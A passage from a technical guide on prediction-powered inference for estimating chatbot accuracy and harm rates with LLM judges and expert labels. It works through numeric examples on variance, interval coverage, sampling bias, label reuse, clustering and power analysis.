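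The variance formula gives how much shrinking the estimated weights could reduce the variance. With 20 labels and cross-fitting, using the rare-harm judge gives 2.27 times the classical variance. Multiplying every estimated weight by 0.13 would reduce this to 0.97 times. With 200 labels, the ideal multiplier is about 0.60, which would reduce the variance from 0.92 to 0.86 times the classical variance. But the ideal multiplier depends on the true covariance, which a small sample estimates poorly.

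Eyre and Madras tested both methods on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had marked as refusals or not. They drew a small labelled set and 1,000 unlabelled answers, estimated the refusal rate, and repeated this 350 times. Over the whole dataset, PPI++ had a lower average error than the classical estimate. The two new methods had lower error than PPI++, and at the smallest sample sizes they cut the classical error by more than a quarter.

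Results for individual language models varied much more. For some, PPI++ and the new methods all reduced the error by about 30%. For others, PPI++ had up to 20% more error than the classical estimate, while the new methods had about 10% less. The gains over the classical estimate were largest at around 20 labels. With more labels, Ridge-PPI became almost identical to PPI++.

They suspect PPI++ fails when the predictions have low variance. In the two subsets they compare, the best weights were similar, but the predictions had twice the variance in the subset where PPI++ succeeded. Low variance can't be the whole explanation, because dividing every prediction by ten reduces the variance a hundredfold but leaves the tuned estimate unchanged. But when yes-or-no predictions have low variance, nearly all of them are the same, so there are very few labelled items from which to estimate how well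 the rarer prediction matches the true label.

Their formula for the loss from an uncertain weight also contains a term that grows with the average prediction. This term should cancel, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the estimate. The rest of the formula agrees with the loss term of Mani and colleagues.

Both remedies add a little bias to reduce variance, and Sigmoid-PPI can become much less accurate than the classical estimate as the labelled set approaches the size of the unlabelled one. Dividing the curve by 1 + r fixed this in the datasets where Eyre and Madras tried it. They measured the error of the estimate, not the coverage of an interval, so their experiments don't show that shrinking fixes under-coverage.

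The *ppi_py* package already shrinks the estimated weight somewhat, because it divides the sample covariance by n instead of n − 1 and clips the weight to between 0 and 1. If the predictions are useless, about half of the estimated weights are negative, and setting those to zero removes roughly half of the extra variance from estimating the weight.

### Using prior knowledge of the predictions

An evaluator may have good reason to think a judge is nearly right on average. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) builds such a belief into the interval through a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst expects before seeing the data. This prior for the rectifier puts most of the probability close to zero.

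A standard 95% interval rejects a candidate value if the data fall in the most extreme 2.5% on either side. FAB-PPI keeps the total at 5% for every candidate but divides it unevenly between the two sides, using the split that gives the shortest interval on average if the prior is right. A wrong prior therefore makes the interval longer without reducing its coverage, at least in large samples.

In one simulation, Cortinovis and Caron used 200 labels and shifted all the predictions by a constant. The width of the PPI++ interval stayed about the same. The FAB-PPI interval was narrower than the PPI++ interval when the shift was close to zero and wider when it was moderate. For large shifts, the FAB-PPI interval kept growing under a normal prior but returned to the width of the PPI++ interval under a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

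The real datasets followed the same pattern. FAB-PPI gave narrower intervals than PPI++ for the AlphaFold, galaxy and deforestation data, with similar coverage. For the median in the gene-expression data, where the predictions are heavily biased, the horseshoe version matched the ordinary prediction-powered methods and the normal version did much worse. In the census regression, both versions did worse than the alternatives on one coefficient when there were few labels.

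Whether a bias is moderate depends on the standard error of the rectifier. The generous judge is 8 points too high on average. That is almost three standard errors with 200 labels, so FAB-PPI could well widen the interval, but less than one with 20 labels, where the prior would probably help.

FAB-PPI doesn't solve the problem of an uncertain weight. Its coverage guarantee assumes that the estimated rectifier is normally distributed and that the analyst has a good estimate of its variance. Both assumptions are least likely to hold when labels are few. FAB-PPI suits an evaluator who has a moderate number of labels and independent evidence that the judge's errors balance out.

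### Reweighting the labelled items

The empirical likelihood method of Wang and colleagues reweights the labelled items so that their average prediction matches the overall average. How labels vary with predictions must still be estimated from the labelled set, and the method's guarantee, like that of PPI++, holds only in large samples.

Empirical likelihood helps in small samples because its interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other, which suits skewed data. For each candidate mean, the analyst finds the most nearly equal weights on the observations that would produce it, and keeps the candidate in the interval if those weights are not too uneven.

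Wang and colleagues simulated 90% intervals for a mean with 100 labels, 10,000 times for each setting. The intervals from every method, including the power-tuned ones, missed the true value about 10% of the time in total. This suggests that under-coverage is no longer a serious problem with 100 labels of a continuous outcome. On skewed data, however, the tuned intervals missed noticeably more often on one side than the other, while the empirical-likelihood intervals were better balanced. A version that used cross-fitted machine learning to decide what to match was less precise than one that matched a few simple averages, because 100 labels provide little data to learn from.

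### Rare outcomes

Rare outcomes can make confidence intervals unreliable even when no predictions are used. With a harm rate of 2%, 200 labelled conversations contain four harmful ones on average, and the number often ranges from one to eight. The normal approximation assumes that the estimated rate is distributed symmetrically around the true rate and that its standard error is known. Neither assumption holds here, because the count can't go below zero but can go well above four, and a sample with few harmful conversations gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

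| Harmful conversations found | Estimated rate | Classical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.5% to 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 1.3% to 6.7% |

If a sample contains at most one harmful conversation, its interval lies entirely below the true rate of 2%. This happens in about 9% of samples, but should happen only 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval. Coverage is about 91%, and nearly all of the misses make the chatbot look safer than it is.

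Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar failures across the whole range of accuracies. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, so the prediction-powered bootstrap would not obviously solve the problem.

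For a plain proportion, the recommended choice is the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising, using the variance implied by each rate instead of the sample's variance. For 4 harmful conversations in 200 it runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, and for none in 200 it runs from 0% to 1.9%.

The Wilson interval can't be applied directly to prediction-powered estimates, because Y − λf is not a yes-or-no quantity. Adding the judge also makes the shortage of positives worse, because the untuned estimate depends on how many harmful conversations the judge misses. A sample of 200 labels contains 0.4 such misses on average, and two in three samples contain none.

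The tuned estimate depends on the number of harmful conversations that the judge flags in the labeled sample, which averages about 3.6 in 200. The best weight is 0.26, but the estimated weight is roughly 0.07 if the sample contains one such conversation and roughly 0.45 if it contains six. If the experts find no harm, the weight, the estimate and the width of the interval are all zero, however many of the other 10,000 conversations the judge flags. Empirical likelihood has the same limitation, because no reweighting of 200 harmless conversations can produce a positive harm rate.

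Cross-fitting estimates each weight from even fewer positives. In about a quarter of samples, at least one half contains no harmful conversations, so the weight estimated from it is zero and the judge's predictions aren't used in the other half.

Methods that choose which items to label as they go can have the same problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe under-coverage for one such method on a dataset of rare events when the labelling budget was limited. Choosing items by their predictions can still increase the number of positives that experts see. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) estimated the yearly number of hate crimes in Swedish police reports, few of which describe hate crimes. They combined a language model's predictions with survey-sampling designs, including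 stratified ones, and found the estimates very efficient. However, their approach relied on having reports that were already labelled to train the model.

An evaluator who already has a simple random sample with four positives should report the Wilson interval from the gold-standard labels alone. Using the judge might reduce the variance by 8%, which is too little to justify an interval whose coverage no one can guarantee.

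## Keeping the interval valid

A wide interval can still be valid. The poor judge's untuned interval extends 9.0 points to either side of the estimate, which makes it nearly useless, but it contains the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. An invalid interval contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level, and you can't tell this from its width, which is often narrower than a valid interval's.

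Prediction-powered intervals remain valid when the predictions are poor, but may not be valid when the data are badly collected. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population, and that the predictor learned nothing from the labels used for inference. Song and colleagues regard both assumptions as largely untestable, so the evaluator has to design the study to make them hold.

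### Labelled items that resemble the rest

Suppose half of the 10,200 questions are easy and half are hard. The generous judge passes 90% of the easy answers, and experts would accept 88%. It passes 66% of the hard answers, and experts would accept 52%. The overall rates are still 78% and 70%, but the judge's pass rate is 2 points too high on easy questions and 14 points too high on hard ones. Suppose also that its verdicts differ from the experts' on 8% of easy answers and 24% of hard ones. The table shows how the untuned interval depends on which 200 answers the experts grade.

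| Answers the experts grade | Average of Y − f | Average estimate | Half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | −8 points | 70% | 5.5 points | 95% |
| 150 easy, 50 hard | −5 points | 73% | 4.8 points | 77% |
| Easy only | −2 points | 76% | 4.0 points | 16% |
| Only those the judge fails | +18 points | 96% | 5.4 points | 0% |
| 150 easy, 50 hard, weighted | −8 points | 70% | 6.9 points | 95% |

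Evaluators often send only flagged answers to experts, because that finds the most faults per hour of expert time. But when the judge fails an answer, Y − f can only be 0 or 1, so the correction can raise the estimate but never lower it. Experts never see the judge's wrong passes, which are its main fault here. The classical estimate does no better, at 88% if the experts grade only easy answers and 18% if they grade only flagged ones.

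The last row corrects for the uneven sample with the inverse-probability weights of the AIPW estimator. Each easy answer had a 150 in 5,100 chance of going to an expert, so it represents 34 answers. Each hard answer had a 50 in 5,100 chance, so it represents 102. With these weights, easy and hard questions each count for half of the average error, which is again 8 points. The interval is valid but wider than the classical interval from a random sample (6.4 points), because half the weight falls on only 50 grades, all from the more error-prone half of the questions.

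*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends this repair to regression coefficients and many other estimands. An item's chance of being labelled may depend on anything the analyst knows about every item, including its prediction. The analyst must know that chance, and it must not be too close to 0 or 1. The method is a weighted version of the prediction-powered bootstrap. It weights each labelled item by one over its chance of being labelled, and each unlabelled item by one over its chance of not being labelled. Items keep these weights when they are resampled. A separate tuning weight, the same in every resample, sets how much the predictions count.

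Kluger and colleagues prove that these intervals are valid in large samples, no matter how poor the predictions are. The method also works when the predictions replace a feature rather than the outcome, such as when a language model sorts questions by topic for a regression.

Weighting cannot correct for texts that had no chance of being labelled. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a guide for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn against the common practice of labelling only texts that contain certain keywords. A model's errors plausibly vary with the words in a text, so labels on those texts may not show how it errs on the others. For rare outcomes, they suggest giving every text some chance of being labelled, and a higher chance to texts whose embedding (a numerical summary of meaning) is close to that of a relevant query.

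Labelling that depends on the outcome itself is harder to correct for. If an evaluator's labels come from user complaints, bad answers will be overrepresented, and nobody knows how much more often users report them than good ones. Song and colleagues simulated this problem with house prices, making homes above a price cut-off 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled as the rest. Every method they tried, including the classical one, gave biased regression coefficients, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier.

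A partial check is to compare the labelled and unlabelled answers on everything known about both, such as question length, topic and the judge's pass rate. In the second row of the table, the judge passes 84% of the labelled answers and 78% of the others. That gap is about two standard errors, so a test on pass rates alone would miss a difference that size nearly half the time. Recording how the labelled answers were picked is more reliable than testing for differences afterwards.

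### Labels from an earlier system

Evaluators are often tempted to reuse old labels, which can bias the estimate. Suppose the 200 expert grades are for last month's chatbot's answers, and the generous judge passes 85% of this month's answers. The ordinary correction subtracts the old average error of 8 points and gives 77%, but the judge's average error may be different for the new chatbot.

Dell and Rambachan describe two other assumptions, either of which would allow old labels to be used to estimate the accuracy of new answers. Outcome stability assumes that experts would accept the same share of the answers the judge passes in both populations, and the same share of those it fails. Experts accepted 85% of the old answers that the judge passed and 18% of those it failed. The judge passed 85% of the new answers, so their accuracy would be 0.85 × 85% + 0.15 × 18%, or about 75%. Measurement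 stability assumes that the judge passes the same share of good answers in both populations, and the same share of bad ones. It passed 94% of the old answers that experts accepted and 40% of those they rejected, so the new accuracy would be (85 − 40)/(94 − 40), or about 83%.

The same data give 75%, 77% or 83%, depending on an assumption that cannot be tested with those data. Angelopoulos and colleagues assumed measurement stability in their plankton study, which is reasonable for a classifier applied to the same kinds of organism each year. The assumption is less safe for a judge, since a new chatbot may make more persuasive mistakes. A fresh random sample of expert grades removes the need to choose an assumption.

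### A judge that has already seen the labels

Suppose the evaluator puts the 200 graded answers into the judge's prompt as worked examples. The judge can then reproduce the experts' grades on those answers while still passing 78% of the others. If it does, every Y − f in the labelled set is zero, so the correction and its standard error are zero too. The interval becomes 77.2% to 78.8%, the same as if the evaluator had taken the judge's grades as true.

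Choosing a prompt on the labelled answers is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, all as lenient and as error-prone as the generous judge, and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts on the 200 labelled answers. In the long run, each prompt disagrees with the experts on 16% of answers. If the prompts err independently, the chosen prompt will, by luck, disagree on only about 11% of the labelled answers. Its average error there will be about 5.6 points instead of 8, so the estimate will average 72.4%, and the half-width will shrink from 5.5 points to 4.6. The effect is smaller with real prompts because they share many mistakes, but adjusting a threshold or rubric on the same labels adds to it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* finds that judging tools rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to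 validate it.

Song and colleagues measured the damage from such "double-dipping" in a regression of house prices on income, night-time lights and road length. They trained a prediction model either on a separate set of labelled homes or on that set plus the 1,000 labelled homes they later used for inference. The results below are for tuned 90% intervals for the income coefficient over 200 runs, with widths relative to the classical interval.

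| Separate training homes | Coverage, labels reused | Width, labels reused | Coverage, labels kept apart | Width, labels kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 91.5% | 0.75 | 93.5% | 0.91 |
| 4,600 | 83.0% | 0.54 | 90.0% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 0.32 | 89.0% | 0.92 |

Reusing the 1,000 homes did no visible harm when they made up only 4% of the training data. When they made up half of it, the interval was a third as wide as the classical one but missed the true value about half the time. Someone comparing only the widths would have preferred it. Coverage fell about as far for the intercept and for night-time lights, but only to 88% for road length. Tuning did not help, because it sets the weight using the same misleadingly small errors.

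The simplest remedy is to set some labels aside for choosing the prompt. With 50 expert grades used for that and 150 for the correction, the generous judge gives a half-width of 6.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the classical interval from all 200. Setting aside those 50 labels is worthwhile only if the prompt search produces a clearly better judge.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid giving up any labels. Their method, cross-prediction, uses every label both to train the predictor and to correct it, but never for the same prediction. With 200 labels and five folds, it works like this:

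1. Split the labelled set at random into five folds of 40.
2. For each fold, train a predictor on the other 160 items.
3. Use that predictor on the 40 items it has not seen and on the whole unlabelled set.
4. Average all five predictors' output over the unlabelled set. Then add the average of Y − f over the 200 labelled items, taking each item's f from the predictor that did not train on it.

The estimate is unbiased because each predictor was trained on neither its held-out fold nor the unlabelled set. The standard error is harder to estimate because the five predictors share most of their training data. Zrnic and Candès prove that the interval is valid in large samples if training is stable, meaning that the predictors converge towards a common average as the number of labels grows. They acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for complex models, but coverage was satisfactory in all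 their experiments.

On the deforestation data, with between 319 and 957 labelled parcels, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either the classical method or a version of prediction-powered inference that set aside a tenth of the labels for training. Training one model on all the labels and correcting it with the same labels gave even narrower intervals, but their coverage fell below the 90% target. The shortfall shrank as the number of labels grew.

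Cross-prediction gives the predictions full weight, so its intervals can also be wider than the classical ones. They were wider in Zrnic and Candès's simulations when the features had no relation to the outcome. In the housing data, Song and colleagues found them about as wide as the classical intervals, and sometimes wider, until they gave the model a strongly predictive extra feature. Song and colleagues point to a later version that adds a tuning weight.

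The same steps work when the evaluator is choosing a judge's prompt instead of training a model. If the chosen prompt differs between folds, the judge must grade the unlabelled set once with each prompt. The evaluator must also work separately within each round when adjusting anything else after seeing expert grades, such as the rubric or the pass threshold.

### The same judge for both sets

The rectifier measures the errors of one particular judge. Suppose the generous judge grades the 200 labelled answers, and its provider then updates the model. The new version is stricter and passes 72% of the other 10,000 answers, only 2 points too many. The evaluator still subtracts the old judge's 8 points and reports 64%, which is 6 points too low.

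Changing a judge's prompt can affect it as much as changing its model. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a system's answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in the judge's prompt. Tilting the examples towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on the NExT-QA benchmark and 15.6 points on MSVD-QA. An equal tilt towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. The experiment used only one system and one judge, so other judges may react less strongly.

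If the evaluator notices the change, they can repair the interval by grading the 200 labelled answers again with the new version and recomputing the correction. They can guard against unannounced changes by shuffling the labelled and unlabelled answers together before judging. An update halfway through then affects the same share of both sets, and the two versions together act as one noisier judge whose average error the rectifier still measures. Dell and Rambachan's checklist for authors includes the model version, the full prompt and the generation settings. It also includes the model's saved outputs, since providers often withdraw old models.

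### Items that come in groups

The standard error formulas assume that items are drawn independently. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and a judge that misreads the passage may misgrade all of them. Suppose the 200 expert grades cover 40 passages with five questions each, and values of Y − f from the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their average is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the formula gives. The generous judge's half-width should be about 8.1 points instead of 5.5, and the interval that ignores the grouping contains the true value about 81% of the time.

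Here, better sampling can help more than a better formula. If the experts grade one question from each of 200 passages, the labelled errors are nearly independent, and the half-width returns to about 5.5 points with no extra grading.

If the data are already grouped, for example by passage, the analyst can treat each group as the unit. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) derives standard errors that allow any dependence within a group, as long as the groups are independent. It also handles partly labelled groups, which make the labelled and unlabelled sets dependent and so violate another assumption of PPI++. On television news data, ordinary PPI++ intervals had coverage below 60%, while the cluster-robust intervals could reach the intended 95%. Kluger and colleagues offer a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

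Both approaches need many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that these standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that the questions in an evaluation often come from only 2 to 10 sources. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors fail on small benchmarks. They propose a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own accuracy, but it covers only gold-standard labels.

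Grouping also matters for cross-prediction. If two questions about one passage fall in different folds, the predictor trains on an item closely related to one it is supposed not to have seen. Keeping each group within a single fold prevents this, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) does so with source documents when it tests simple predictors.

### Experts who err or disagree

The correction moves the estimate towards the result the experts would give if they labelled every answer. If the experts are wrong, more labels or a better judge will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Suppose 70% of the answers are good, and the experts accept all of those but also a tenth of the bad ones. The method then estimates that 73% are good.

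When grades are pass or fail, random grading errors cause bias even if experts are equally likely to misgrade good and bad answers. If they misgrade a random 5% of answers, a true accuracy of 70% would be measured as 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 5% = 68%. On a continuous scale, errors that average zero would only widen the interval.

Errors that the experts share with the judge are the hardest to detect, because they can bias the estimate while narrowing the interval. Suppose the experts see the generous judge's verdict before they grade and overturn only half of its mistakes. The measured average error falls from 8 points to 4, which raises the estimate from 70% to 74%, and the half-width shrinks from 5.5 points to 4.0. Experts should therefore grade without seeing the judge's verdict.

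When experts disagree, the evaluator has to decide what to estimate. In *SparkMe* (2026), three people scored how fully interview answers covered a topic, on a scale from 1 to 5, to check a language-model judge. All three gave the same score on only 39% of items. The final label was the majority score or, if there was none, the rounded mean. The way scores are combined affects the result. An answer that 60% of experts would accept has a 60% chance of passing if one randomly chosen expert judges it, but a 65% chance if the majority of three decides. Both rules are defensible, but an evaluator must pick one, apply it to every labelled item and report it.

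Dell and Rambachan argue that the labelled set should be the researcher's "measurement at its best", meaning a modest, closely supervised sample with a written rubric that settles borderline cases. In their view, labels with arbitrary errors cannot correct arbitrary errors in the predictions. Their checklist covers how annotators were trained, how often they agreed and how they resolved disagreements.

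Replacing the experts with a panel of language models is risky because the models may agree on a wrong answer. In theory, three judges are enough to estimate each one's error rate without gold-standard labels, provided that each is better than chance and that their errors are independent given the true answer. But language models share training data and methods, and Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that they tend to fail on the same items, especially the more capable models. Recent work that Dell and Rambachan describe allows for a limited amount of shared error, but it produces a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

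## Deciding how many items to label, and which

The variance of the tuned estimate depends on the number of labels, the size of the unlabelled set and the correlation between predictions and labels. An evaluator who can roughly estimate the correlation before the study can therefore calculate how many expert labels are needed for a given precision.

### The planning formula

Suppose the 95% interval should extend h to either side of the estimate. The variance must then be (h/1.96)². Without predictions, this takes

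n₀ = Var(Y) × (1.96/h)²

labels. Setting the tuned variance, (Var(Y)/n)(1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)), to the same target gives a quadratic equation in n, whose positive solution is

n = [n₀ − N + √((n₀ − N)² + 4N n₀(1 − ρ²))]/2

When N is much larger than n₀, this is close to n₀(1 − ρ²), so the share of labels saved is roughly ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* derives both results and offers the second as a rule of thumb.

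For the chatbot, Var(Y) is 0.21, so a half-width of 3 points takes 897 expert grades without a judge. With 10,000 unlabelled answers, the judges from earlier sections reduce that number as follows.

| Judge | Correlation | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 897 |
| Poor | 0.09 | 890 |
| Generous | 0.60 | 592 |
| Good | 0.69 | 486 |

The formula holds N fixed while n grows. If the labelled answers are instead drawn from a fixed pool of M, the solution is simpler: n = n₀(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²n₀/M). With a pool of 10,200 answers, the number of labels required with the good judge is again 486.

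For a hypothesis test, the evaluator replaces 1.96 with 2.80, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size h at the 5% level. If the chatbot is 3 points away from a 70% benchmark, detecting the difference would take about 1,830 grades without a judge and about 1,030 with the good judge.

### Planning from a pilot

For pass-or-fail grades, three commonly reported figures are enough to calculate the correlation: the share of answers that experts accept (p), the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. For the good judge, these are 70%, 90% and 80%, which give the pass rate, covariance and correlation as before.

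If no such figures exist, the evaluator needs a pilot, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. The next table is for a pilot estimate of 0.69 and uses a large-sample approximation for yes-or-no grades.

| Pilot size | 95% range for the correlation | Grades needed at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 to 0.86 | 757 to 258 |
| 200 | 0.57 to 0.79 | 624 to 360 |

In a pilot of 50 answers, the good judge and the experts disagree on only six or seven, and the estimate depends mostly on those. The acceptance rate is also uncertain. If it is 50%, the worst case, n₀ rises by 19%.

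If the plan assumes the wrong correlation, the interval's width changes but its coverage does not. For example, if the evaluator collects 486 grades and the true correlation is 0.41, the half-width is 3.7 points instead of the planned 3. An evaluator who can't accept a wider interval should plan for the low end of the range of correlations.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* tests the method on three biomedical datasets, estimating average blood pressure, the share of skin images showing melanoma, and the difference between the shares of two types of pancreas cell. In each dataset, a quarter of the data was used to train the models, 15% was used as the pilot, and the remaining 60% was treated as the population. The planned test was run on 500 resamples to see how often it detected the effect, with a target of 80%.

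| Study | Prediction from | ρ² | Labels, classical | Labels, tuned | Power achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types | Donor identity | 0.14 | 785 | 740 | 83% |
| Cell types | 20 genes | 0.98 | 785 | 306 | 84% |
| Blood pressure | Age | 0.22 | 187 | 149 | 84% |
| Blood pressure | Five characteristics | 0.26 | 187 | 142 | 81% |
| Melanoma | Patient metadata | 0.03 | 1,334 | 1,299 | 87% |
| Melanoma | Image embeddings | 0.03 | 1,334 | 1,296 | 83% |

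The rule of thumb fails for the 20-gene model, which explains 98% of the variance but saves only 61% of the labels, because there were only 500 unlabelled cells. Even with perfect predictions on those cells, the plan would still need 285 labels. By the same formula, 1,000 unlabelled cells would have cut it to about 50. In the melanoma study, the limit was that only 1.8% of images showed melanoma. This kept both models' correlations from exceeding 0.2, even though the image model ranked images clearly better than the metadata model did.

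Planning was easier in these studies than in most real evaluations because the pilots were so large. They contained 727 cells, 748 patients and 5,090 images, far more than the studies planned with the best models. The studies are therefore good evidence for the formula, but weak evidence that an evaluator can plan well from 50 labels.

### When more judging stops paying

Suppose an expert grade costs $5 and a judge call 1 cent. The labelled answers need a judge's grade as well. For a half-width of 3 points with the good judge, the costs are:

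| Unlabelled answers | Expert grades | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (no judge) | 897 | $4,485 |
| 1,000 | 633 | $3,181 |
| 2,000 | 560 | $2,826 |
| 5,000 | 505 | $2,580 |
| 10,000 | 486 | $2,535 |
| 100,000 | 468 | $3,345 |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 unlabelled answers costs $10 and saves $365 of expert time. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 costs $900 and saves $90. Minimising the total cost gives the best number of judged answers per expert grade:

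√[(ρ²/(1 − ρ²)) × (price of an expert grade/price of a judge call)]

For the good judge, this ratio is about 21.5, which gives roughly 10,400 judged answers. Because of the square root, the ratio doubles only when judge calls cost a quarter as much. In simulations with 50 labels, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* likewise found that the gains levelled off at 10 to 20 unlabelled items per label.

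At the best ratio, the total cost is

n₀ × [√(expert price × (1 − ρ²)) + √(judge price × ρ²)]²

The total cost is about $3,060 with the generous judge at 1 cent a call, and about $2,530 with the good judge at the same price. The good judge remains the cheaper choice overall until its price reaches almost 12 cents a call, at which point the evaluator would use it on about 3,400 answers. A modest rise in correlation can thus justify a much more expensive judge, because expert time makes up most of the total cost. The poor judge saves about a dollar, not counting the time spent writing its prompt.

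### Setting the weight and the label share by group

So far every item has had the same chance of going to an expert. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the items into groups (strata) in advance, because a judge may be reliable on some kinds of question and unreliable on others. Group k makes up a known share w_k of the population. The method computes a tuned estimate in each group and adds them up, each multiplied by w_k. The weight on the predictions is now specific to the group:

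λ_k = Cov_k(Y, f)/((1 + n_k/N_k)Var_k(f))

The best share of the labels for group k is

w_k s_k/(sum of w_j s_j over all groups)

where s_k is the standard deviation of Y − λ_k f within the group. Large groups get more labels, and so do groups where the judge leaves more of the variation unexplained.

Take the earlier example in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. The generous judge disagrees with the experts on 8% of easy answers and 24% of hard ones. The best weights are about 0.63 and 0.55, and s_k is about 0.26 for easy questions and 0.42 for hard ones. With 200 expert grades, the half-widths are:

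| Design | Easy | Hard | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample, one weight | about 100 | about 100 | 5.1 points |
| Fixed group sizes, separate weights | 100 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| Best label shares, separate weights | 76 | 124 | 4.8 points |

The gain is small, equivalent to raising the effective sample size from 309 to about 357. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for a mean, stratifying and allocating labels in proportion to group size never widens the interval in large samples, even with a single common weight. It narrows the interval whenever the average label or the average prediction differs between groups.

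The best label shares depend on s_k, which is unknown before labelling. Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated probabilities. In tests on multilingual summaries, question answering and the galaxy images, they divided the items into ten groups by the judge's scores. At best, their intervals were narrower than the classical ones by 20% for the summaries, 30% for question answering and 35% for the galaxies, compared with 10%, 20% and 25% for PPI++. They also report that 300 ratings of summaries gave the same precision as 600. Matching the precision of twice as many ratings requires an interval 29% narrower, so this result and the 20% reduction for summaries are consistent only if they refer to different sample sizes.

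### Grouping by the judge's score

Much of this gain may be possible without the correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared methods on three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems, whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Their reference method uses the judge's scores only to sort answers into ten bins. People then label the same fraction of each bin, and the estimate is the weighted average of their grades.

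On the preference data, skipping the bins raised the average squared error by 7% to 62%. With the bins in place, even the best possible linear correction, computed from all the human labels, removed only another 1% to 5% across all the main tests. The correction adds little because it uses the same information as the bins. It adjusts for a labelled set that happens to contain too many high-scoring answers, which binning already prevents.

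A pass-or-fail judge illustrates the equivalence. Suppose experts grade 138 answers that the good judge passed and 62 that it failed, matching its overall pass rate of 69%. The labeled sample then has no imbalance to correct. The weighted average of the experts' grades has almost exactly the same variance as the tuned estimate, and the evaluator does not need to estimate λ.

Grading 80 of the failed answers instead of 62 cuts the variance by less than 4%, even though the experts' verdicts vary more on failed answers. For rare outcomes the gain can be much larger. The rare-harm judge flags 6.7% of conversations, so a random sample of 200 contains about 13 flagged ones. The best allocation includes 82 flagged conversations and reduces the half-width from 1.7 points to 1.0. However, in only about 22% of samples will the other 118 conversations include a harmful one that the judge missed. In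 the rest, the usual standard error is calculated as if the missed-harm rate were exactly zero, so the reported interval is too narrow.

Small groups can increase the error. Estimating a separate λ in each of ten bins made the results on the preference data 3% to 9% worse than not correcting at all. In one dataset with four task types, ten bins per type created 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of those groups received only two labels each, and five bins per type gave a lower error.

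### Labelling the items the judge is likely to get wrong

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, go further and give each item its own chance of being labelled. Let M be the number of items in the pool, n the average number of labels the budget allows, and u a guess at the size of the judge's error on an item. The chance of labelling the item is

π = (n/M) × u/(average of u)

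For a yes-or-no outcome, u can be 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the judge's probability of a pass. An answer with p = 0.5 is then ten times as likely to go to an expert as one with p = 0.95. For numerical outcomes, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict the size of the error. The estimate is the AIPW one, with π as each item's chance of being labelled:

(1/M) × [sum of f over all items + sum of (Y − f)/π over the labelled items]

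With equal chances, this is the untuned estimate averaged over the whole pool. The variance is

(1/M) × (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)²(1/π − 1)])

and it is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. Because the formula contains the squared error itself and not its variance, a judge's average bias adds to the width, which it does not do in the ordinary method.

In their experiments, Zrnic and Candès compared the number of labels each method needed for 90% intervals of the same width:

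| Estimand | Saved relative to classical | Saved relative to uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation of income to age | about 80% | over 60% |
| Odds ratio from AlphaFold | over 75% | 20–25% |

Most of the large savings in the first column come from the predictions rather than the choice of items. For Biden's approval, uniform sampling with the same predictions already saved about 80%. The income result is the exception. For a regression coefficient, the rule also favours people whose characteristics give them more influence on the coefficient, which probably explains part of the gain.

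### When confidence misleads

Both methods use the judge's confidence to estimate where it is likely to be wrong, so experts are less likely to check its confident errors. Suppose the judge's confidence lowers an answer's chance of being labelled to 0.1%. If an expert does grade that answer, the answer gets a weight of 1,000. In a pool of 10,200, a single wrong verdict by the judge on such an answer then moves the estimate by about 10 percentage points.

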